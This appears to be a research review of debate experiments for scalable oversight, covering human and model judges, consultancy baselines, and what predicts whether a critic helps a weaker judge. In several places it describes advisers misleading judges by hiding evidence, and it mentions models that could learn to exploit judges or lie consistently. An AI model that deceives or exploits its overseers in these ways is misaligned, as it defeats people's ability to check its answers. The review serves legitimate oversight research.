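Many debate experiments train neither the debaters nor the judge. People or existing models argue in front of a judge, and researchers count how often the judge picks the right answer. The results differ widely, mostly for two reasons. In some experiments the judge can see all the evidence, while in others only the debaters can. The comparison with a single adviser also depends on which answer that adviser has to defend.

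### Human debaters

The first two studies found no benefit from debate. They are *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, both by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022). People wrote the arguments and other people judged them, using the short stories from QuALITY that Arnesen and colleagues also used later. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Elasky and colleagues group both studies with the cases where the judge could see the story, which leaves a debater little to reveal.

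In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues gave the judge a question about a story and two possible answers, but hid the story itself. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of exact quotation, which the software marked as genuine. One round of debate could therefore reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. In the single-adviser format, a consultant got twice the space, so the judge could read the same amount per round in both formats. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

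Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Of the judges' errors in consultancy, 52% came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In debate, 46% of the errors came from the honest debater overlooking a useful argument or quotation, and in 33% the judge had ended the debate too early.

The comparison was not fully controlled. The researchers began collecting data in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy format until June, when some judges had months of practice. If that practice mattered, it probably helped consultancy and made debate's lead look smaller.

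When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two formats. They suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deceiving the judge as a consultant or at arguing as a debater, or that their prompts didn't bring out its abilities.

### Model debaters and a hidden story

The difference reappeared with stronger debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story, with GPT-4 Turbo arguing. They generated sixteen versions of each speech and kept the one rated most convincing by another copy of the model, which hadn't read the story either. Both formats had three rounds and a total limit of 900 words. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 judgments on 47 questions.

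| Judge | Alone, without the story | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 60% for people working alone comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so it is only a rough comparison. A model that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

Selecting more persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, but selecting more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Khan and colleagues found that consultants gained more from this selection when they were defending the wrong answer. They suspect this is because the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers.

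The human judges' mistakes show that the opponent helped by bringing out evidence the judge would have missed. Suppose a consultant has to argue, wrongly, that the narrator trusts a stranger. The consultant can quote one friendly remark and leave out the scene where the narrator hides his money. The judge doesn't know about the scene, so the judge's questions are unlikely to bring it out. In debate, the opponent can quote it. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In debate, the most common problem, present in 67% of the wrong verdicts, was that the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations badly.

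Quotations mattered more than arguments. Khan and colleagues tested the model judge with arguments alone, quotations alone, and both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

Longer exchanges didn't help either. The model judge did best after one or two rounds of debate, and people were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Debate in this setting seems to work mainly because each side presents evidence that the other leaves out. Irving and colleagues hoped that an opponent would also expose the flaws in a false argument.

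### When the judge sees everything

On tasks like checking the product program, the judge can see everything, so an opponent helps only if it points out a problem that the judge can then understand.

Khan and colleagues had tried this kind of task first, with little success. On nine of the ten sets of questions with no hidden evidence, GPT-4 was less accurate after judging a debate between copies of itself than when it answered directly. The comparison was somewhat unfair to debate, because they compared it with the best of several ways of asking the model directly. But Claude 2, a weaker judge, didn't benefit from judging debates between copies of GPT-4 either.

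Kenton and colleagues then compared both kinds of task in a single study, using 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the questions were about an article that only the debaters could read. Five sets covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden from the judge, and the last contained questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, played the debaters and consultants. The judges were three weaker models and another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

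Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy on both kinds of text question. The comparison with a judge working alone came out differently:

| Judge | Debate against judging alone, article hidden | Debate against judging alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

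Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters it judged. Those two rows show one small gain and one unclear result. The gain could be due to chance, because four independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no clear difference (p = 0.11).

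Every judge, including the weakest, gained more from reading the article than from debate, even where debate helped most. So a judge that can read the evidence should do so. The results with hidden articles are mainly relevant when it can't, for example because there is too much material.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's reasoning. Similarly, in the product program, an opponent who correctly names the list 1, 2 achieves nothing if the judge makes a mistake tracing the two numbers through the code. Asking the judges to reason step by step before the verdict tended to lower their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning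 and ignored better reasoning in the debate.

Debate beats consultancy more consistently than it beats a judge working alone. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate beat consultancy for all five types of judge it tested, including people, when they judged whether factual claims were true. The highest accuracy, 78.5%, came from model judges that took on the profile of a human judge, in debates where the debaters knew that profile. However, these results are strong evidence for debate only if consultancy is a fair comparison.

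### An adviser who has to be wrong

The usual consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so always believing it gives a judge 50% accuracy, however knowledgeable the consultant is. If the consultant could instead give its own answer and was right 84% of the time, always believing it would give the judge 84% accuracy.

Michael and colleagues chose the even split to give the judge of a consultancy the same starting odds as the judge of a debate, where one side always defends the right answer and the other the wrong one. They also wanted to imitate the worst case of training on human feedback, in which people can't distinguish true answers from false ones and the model learns only to sound right. The split is reasonable as a stress test, but it gives a misleading estimate of how much an opponent adds to ordinary advice, because ordinary advisers are not wrong half the time. Kenton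 and colleagues call assigned consultancy a weak baseline for this reason. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes debate's lead specifically as a finding about consultants who have to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Open consultancy removes this handicap. Kenton and colleagues imitated it by keeping only those of their existing consultations in which the assigned answer matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. They selected debates in the same way to imitate open debate. The model's own answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

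Debate no longer led in overall accuracy. When the article was hidden from the judges, they did better with open consultancy than with open debate. When nothing was hidden, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did worse with debate than with consultancy.

The results look different when separated by whether the adviser was right. If it was right, an opponent made the judge slightly less accurate, presumably by talking it out of some correct answers. If it was wrong, the judge was much more likely to notice with an opponent present. Suppose that a judge with a single adviser reaches the right verdict 95% of the time when the adviser is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, and that an opponent changes these figures to 88% and 60%. (These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Kenton and colleagues found.) Which format is more accurate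 then depends on how often the adviser is right:

| Adviser is right | Judge's accuracy, open consultancy | Judge's accuracy, open debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 57.5% | 74.0% |
| 80% of the time | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| 90% of the time | 87.5% | 85.2% |

With these figures, the two formats are equally accurate when the adviser is right about 85% of the time. If the adviser is right more often than that, adding an opponent makes the judge less accurate on average. Someone who only wants the most correct answers from a reliable model might then leave the opponent out. There is more reason to keep the opponent when the verdicts are used to train the model, because every wrong answer the judge accepts teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

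Open consultancy is a hard baseline to beat, but Elasky and colleagues found that when the judge could see everything, adding a critic produced an overall gain for three of their five pairs of models.

### Two advisers who never reply

In double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, but neither adviser responds to the other. Comparing it with debate tests whether rebuttals add anything to hearing both sides. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment with trained debaters, double consultancy closed most of the gap between single consultancy and debate.

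The studies with untrained debaters support the same conclusion, although they didn't test double consultancy itself. In the standard format of both Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, debaters write at the same time and see each other's speeches only in the next round. A one-round debate is therefore almost a double consultancy, except that each debater knows it has an opponent. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between one round and three, and Khan and colleagues' model judge did best after one or two rounds, so neither study shows much benefit from rebuttal.

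Rebuttal could still be useful in general, because untrained models may just be bad at it. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the wrong verdicts in debate, the debater with the right answer hadn't properly responded to its opponent. Kenton and colleagues expect that models trained to debate might make better use of the later rounds.

### Advice that is usually right

People who use a chatbot normally expect it to be right most of the time, so they tend to accept what it tells them and interpret further evidence in its favour. This is confirmation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether simple forms of help could counteract it. In both studies, participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct, and its answers were right 75% of the time.

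In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People may have done well partly by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and believing the model when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. The new questions therefore covered obscure subjects: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language.

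The first study had 192 participants, who answered four questions each:

1. The participant guessed the answer and stated how likely it was to be right.
2. Half the participants then read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. The other half skipped this step.
3. Everyone questioned the model freely.
4. The participant gave a final answer and probability.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. The model gave each of the 192 participants one wrong answer, and 72 of them (about 38%) caught it. This implies that participants were right only about 82% of the time when the model was right, so doubting its correct answers lowered their accuracy more than catching its mistakes raised it.

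Even the 38% makes the result look better than it is. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant had noticed contradictions in the model's replies, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that lies consistently.

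Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. But participants who read both moved less towards the model's answer, and they were more often right when the model was wrong. Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern with model judges in open debate, but Recchia and colleagues noticed it in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. Neither argument included a rebuttal of the other, so the study tested something closer to double consultancy than to debate.

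The second study gave people more time and access to outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, one suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of the word GPT-4 had translated as "cry".

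The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups again did about as well as someone who always accepted the model's answer. After their research, participants were also more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

These results don't show how an opposing prover would have affected the freelancers, because nobody argued against GPT-4's answer. GPT-4 also wrote the list, which covered where to look but not what people would find there. An opponent could have told them that the word means something else, and they could have checked that claim in a dictionary. The results do show that time, money and the internet don't automatically make someone a good verifier, and that any oversight format needs to do better than simply believing the model.

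### What the judges could learn

These experiments measure only how much debate or a single adviser helps the judge immediately, not how much the judge learns from either. A format that gives little immediate help might still teach the judge more, for instance if an opponent's objections show the judge which questions it should have asked.

The judges did get some chances to learn. Michael and colleagues showed them the correct answer after every debate so that they could adjust their strategy after mistakes. Part of the 84% may therefore reflect practice with feedback. Khan and colleagues gave their human judges feedback only during initial training. Kenton and colleagues never trained their model judges, and adding up to six worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference.

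In a small test, Khan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as a judge on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' human debates. When they trained it to predict only the correct answer, its accuracy rose to about the level of Claude 2.1, a stronger model without such training. Its accuracy fell when they also trained it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning. So an ordinary judge can get better at judging debates if it is trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues later suggested that a little training of this kind might let debate beat a judge working alone.

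But GPT-3.5 couldn't see the story here either, so it may have learned to weigh quotations more sensibly without getting better at checking an argument. Khan and colleagues trained it only on debates, so their test can't show whether 569 labelled consultancies would have taught it as much.

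## What predicts whether an opposing prover will help?

Some untrained judges did better with an opponent present, and others did no better or did worse. In several 2026 studies, researchers looked for something they could measure in advance to predict which would happen. They disagree on what to measure, and on whether weak judges have more to gain than strong ones.

### Five pairings of debater and judge

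Elasky and colleagues make the most specific proposal, based on their proposer-critic debates. The proposer and critic are copies of one strong model, and a weaker model that can see everything judges whether the proposer's solution is correct. The baseline, open consultancy, has no critic.

The experiments used 976 problems from CodeContests+, a collection of competitive programming problems with strengthened tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects the grids in each pair, and applies it to a new grid.

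Macro-F1 measures the judge's performance by averaging two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. The score for correct solutions is 2a/(2a + e), where a is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts and e is the total number of wrong verdicts. For incorrect solutions, a is instead the number the judge rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time, but its F1 scores are 0.82 and 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. A judge that rejects 15 correct solutions and accepts 15 incorrect ones also makes 30 mistakes, but its macro-F1 is 0.64.

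| Debater, judge | Task | Share each can solve | Critic's lead over the judge (points) | Gain from debate (points) | How often the judge checks, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | About 19 | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | About 17 | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | About 12 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
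| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | About −6 | 1.4 (p = 0.23) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | 0.7 | −0.2 (p = 0.93) | 67% → 53% |

The approximate leads are calculated from Elasky and colleagues' published counts of right and wrong verdicts. The first three gains remain significant after correcting for the five pairings tested. In the last two pairings, the experiment could have missed a gain of up to 3 to 5 points.

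Where debate helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. False acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, as a share of all verdicts. In the first pairing, about 26% of the solutions were wrong, and the judge accepted roughly 60% of those in consultancy and a third in debate. False rejections fell by less than 2 points in all three pairings.

The 14-point gain in the first pairing depends partly on the judge's prompt, which included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace an example for itself. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate. This reduced the gain to 7.3 points, which they consider the more reliable figure. They didn't repeat the test with the puzzles.

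### The critic's lead over the judge

The first part of their condition is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. They measure this by comparing the macro-F1 of the critic's "agree" or "disagree" verdicts with that of the judge when it sees only the problem and the solution. The critic scored clearly higher in the three pairings that gained from debate, but not in the other two.

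The overall difference in ability between debater and judge predicts the results less well. Debate helped the judge in the first pairing, where the debater solves 8.5 percentage points more of the programming problems than the judge. It did not help in the gpt-oss pairing, where the difference is almost the same (8.7 points), or in the last pairing, where it is larger (13.2 points).

It also isn't enough for a debater to be better at checking solutions than at finding them. Every debater was, including the two whose criticism didn't help. They solved 60–74% of the problems but judged 76–91% of solutions correctly.

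A critic's skill matters only relative to the judge's. The Opus critic, which helped, had a macro-F1 of about 0.74, and the two critics that didn't help had 0.73 and 0.74. But the Opus judge scored 0.62 alone, while gpt-oss-20B scored 0.79 and Qwen3-4B scored 0.73. This comparison is rough because Opus worked on different tasks.

In a better test, Elasky and colleagues also kept the debates the same but replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had played both debaters. The judge's score rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but only from 0.83 to 0.84 in debate, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the shorter prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points, which is no longer significant.

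Some of this relationship is arithmetic, because the critic's lead would predict the gain even for a judge who checked nothing. A judge who always copied the critic would match the critic's score, so its gain over judging alone would equal the critic's lead. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score with the critic present was within 3 points of the critic's own, close to what copying would produce.

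### A judge who checks

The second part of the condition is that the judge must check the critic's statement, not just summarise it. To measure this, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' written verdicts and answer a fixed set of questions about each, such as whether the judge itself had worked through the solution. The rates in the table cover only correct verdicts.

In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judges checked less when a critic was present. The checking rate for gpt-oss-20B fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and to 16% when the judge read only the critic's first statement.

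One of its debates concerned a program that should print 1 when the input is 0, but prints 4. The critic named this input but misreported what the program prints. The judge then wrote a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for 0, though the code contains no such rule. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

No human has checked Claude Opus's ratings, and each rate for the programming tasks is based on only 51 to 89 verdicts. A fall from 82% to 16% is too large to be sampling error, but the absolute rates are less certain.

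A bigger difficulty is that the two parts of the condition were always either both met or both unmet. If the critic has no lead, a judge that copies it gains nothing, so the two failures don't show that poor checking did any harm. Pairing a strong critic with a judge that rarely checks, such as Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3-4B, would test this. The opposite pairing would also be informative, because a judge that checks carefully might gain even from a critic with no lead, by keeping the objections that hold up and dismissing the rest. If so, the lead wouldn't be necessary.

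Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings support a hypothesis but don't establish a law. They add that they can't cleanly separate the critic's lead from broader differences in capability, because the successful pairings were the most capable ones.

### Opposition or a second opinion?

In the three successful pairings, when the judge saw the debate only up to the end of the critic's first statement, it reached the same verdict as in the full debate in 94–99% of cases, and its macro-F1 didn't measurably change. A single independent critique therefore gave most of the benefit. For the Gemini models, it cost about 13 cents per puzzle, compared with 49 cents for the full debate.

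The setup that remains looks more like a second opinion than a contest. The prompt for the programming tasks calls the review "COLLABORATIVE" and tells the critic that it loses if it disagrees with a solution the judge finds correct. The critics agreed with the proposer in roughly two thirds to four fifths of cases. In Hammond and Adam-Day's debates, by contrast, one prover always argued for rejection, and the trained verifier rejected too many correct programs.

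The Opus pairing is the clearest case of a critic helping by agreeing. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solutions, it rejected many correct ones. After it read the critic's first statement, its acceptance rate rose by 33 percentage points for correct solutions and by 8.5 for incorrect ones. An opponent that had to object every time could hardly have had this effect.

But a second adviser doesn't always help. Elasky and colleagues also tried double consultancy, in which a second consultant wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the first consultant's. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.72, which could be chance (p = 0.24). With the smaller ones, it fell from 0.69 to 0.64 (p = 0.003). Since neither consultant commented on the other's solution, the judge had more to read but no independent assessment of either one.

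The results therefore fit the idea that the judge needs an informed opinion on the solution it is judging, but they don't show that the opinion has to come from an opponent. Testing a critic that always objects and another that gives its verdict without reasons would help settle this. If a bare verdict helped just as much, the judge would be benefiting from the critic's skill rather than its arguments.

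A cooperative critic also has to be honest. The critics had no motive to mislead the judge, but they still erred towards approval. They endorsed a wrong solution in 7–20% of all cases and objected to a correct one in 1–11%. Rewarding a critic for finding faults might counteract this bias, which is a reason to keep some opposition.

The experiments by Arcadia Alignment and by Kenton and colleagues suggest that rebuttals may also matter more once the proposer has learned to exploit the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested only models that hadn't trained against the judge, and they don't claim that their finding applies to training.

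### Letting the advisers change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, go further and ask the two models to settle their dispute themselves. They chose 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. In disagreement resolution, the models have up to five turns. In each turn, they:

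1. identify the crux, the specific point on which their disagreement depends;
2. reconsider how confident they are in each answer;
3. keep their own answer or adopt the other model's.

The discussion stops when the two models agree. A weak judge then reads it and answers the question. In debate, each model has to defend its first answer throughout. The table averages over two pairs of advisers, two weak judges and three sets of questions.

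| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| First answer of the better adviser, without a judge | 64.6% |

Debate did very badly here. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50%. The judge did better reading the two advisers' cases separately than reading an argument between them. But even disagreement resolution did slightly worse than taking the better adviser's first answer, although a user wouldn't necessarily know which adviser was better.

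The judge had little influence on the result of disagreement resolution. The advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues explain the consequence with a simple model. Let T be the share of discussions that end in agreement on the right answer, D the share that end without agreement, and q the judge's chance of picking the right side of a dispute. Leaving aside a few small errors, the judge's accuracy is:

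- T + qD in disagreement resolution
- q in debate

When D is close to zero, a better judge makes almost no difference to disagreement resolution. In debate, a better judge raises q directly. With a very weak judge, q is about one half, and disagreement resolution does better than debate as long as the advisers usually settle on the truth.

The experiment roughly fits this pattern. With the weakest judges, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average. With two stronger groups of judges, debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

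However, this comparison covers only one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the ranking of the judges is fragile. On one set of 126 questions, the two weak judges' unaided scores differed by only two questions. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 3.6 points with the lower-scoring judge and by 15.9 points with the other, the reverse of the predicted order.

The method also gives up much of the protection a judge is supposed to provide, because the judge almost always accepts a false answer if both advisers settle on it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers mostly follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say debate is similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. But debate at least gives one adviser a reason to object.

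### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, suggest that whether debate helps depends on the kind of judge. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both sides in debate and for one assigned side in consultancy.

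The researchers designed the study to separate the effect of debate from judges' prior beliefs. Judges first chose between two general statements, such as that someone has or has not built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements on the same subject, for example about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they chose between the specific statements again. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of judges with true and false general beliefs.

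| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| 80 people | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Below 0.01 |

Of the people who read a debate, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one and 4 switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one, but the consultants still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

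The result for people is encouraging but less solid than it looks from the p-value. With 92 participants, a final accuracy of 57.6% is compatible with guessing. This group also started unusually low, which left more room to improve. Carro and colleagues had two further groups read debates before a group discussion. These groups started at about 50% and gained 11 and 4 points from the debate, but neither gain is significant after correction. Another group answered a question about a different aspect of the same subject after the debate. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on the new question. This difference isn't significant either, so there is little evidence that the benefit carries over.

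The title also overstates the case against model judges, since GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Many of the models already knew the facts. They were right about 80% of the time on average before the debate, so they had less to learn from it than people did.

Carro and colleagues wrote a true or false general belief into the judge's instructions to give the models false beliefs comparable to people's. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of two models, GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%). Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear change overall, but its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when its instructions contained a false belief.

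An instructed belief isn't quite the same as a real one. Carro and colleagues told the model to answer from the assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false belief may have been following the first instruction. They acknowledge this conflict, and it makes it hard to tell whether people judge debates better than the models do or the models were partly playing a role.

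### Does a weaker judge gain more or less?

The proposed predictors conflict most directly on whether weaker judges gain more from debate. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped less when they used a stronger judge, which suggests that they do. But Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest judges in Carro and colleagues' study, lost 25 points, and Jiang and colleagues found that weak judges did better when they didn't have to decide a debate.

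*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo points, a scale best known from chess, to measure the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. According to Elasky and colleagues, the overseer's success rate fell in all four games that Engels and colleagues tested as the overseen system grew stronger. At a given gap, the success rate was highest in debate.

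This doesn't show that debate is the best way to oversee a particular task. The other three games were Mafia (in which players hide their roles), a game about code with a hidden backdoor, and a war game. An overseer may do worse in Mafia than in debate just because Mafia is harder to oversee. Comparing the protocols would require using them all on the same task.

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because Engels and colleagues measure how often oversight succeeds, whereas Elasky and colleagues measure how much the critic helps. In the experiment with the two Qwen judges, the stronger judge did at least as well as the weaker one in both formats, but gained less from the critic because it needed less help. So as the judge gets weaker, oversight can succeed less often even though the critic helps more.

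That leaves the judges who were weak and still gained nothing. A rough formula helps here:

gain ≈ u × (c − j)

Here c is the critic's score, j is the judge's score alone, and u is the share of the critic's lead that the judge manages to use. A weaker judge has a lower j, which increases the possible gain, but it may also have a lower u. Suppose the critic scores 0.86. A judge who scores 0.80 alone and uses the whole lead gains 6 points, and one who scores 0.66 and also uses the whole lead gains 20. If a third judge scores 0.55 but uses only a tenth of the lead, it gains about 3. (The third judge is invented, but the second resembles Qwen3.5-35B.)

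On this account, judges gain most when they are weak enough to need the critic but able to use what it says. Carro and colleagues tentatively propose something similar, that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is neither very small nor very large. Their human judges do not fit this well, because they improved even though they were presumably further from the debaters in ability than any of the model judges.

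One explanation is that a single scale of ability doesn't separate knowing facts from weighing arguments. Most participants knew little about supersonic aircraft, but they could follow a short argument about whether airlines had flown them. Gemma had more factual knowledge beforehand but did worse after the arguments. Its result is also the closest thing to the missing test of a strong debater with a judge who can't use its help. The match is inexact because one debater always had to defend the false statement, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critic could give its honest opinion.

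Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's lead on a small set of problems with known answers before relying on debate. Smaller leads take more problems to detect. Their estimates of debate's gain have a margin of error of about 4 points with 976 problems and 8 to 10 points with 120. A test on about a hundred problems could therefore detect a lead of 17 points but would probably miss a lead of 5.

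The known answers used to score the judge also have to be right. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, debate appeared to raise the judge's false acceptance rate from 30%, when it saw only the solution, to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to errors in the benchmark, and an automated review flagged problems in 57% of its tasks. One task description specified a series of dates that included both the first and last day, but the test required one day fewer, so a judge that accepted a program following the description was marked wrong.

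A measurement made before training also may not hold afterwards. A critic that starts with a clear lead could lose it by learning to object even to correct solutions, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did. Anyone who trains with debate would therefore have to repeat the measurement as the critic changes.
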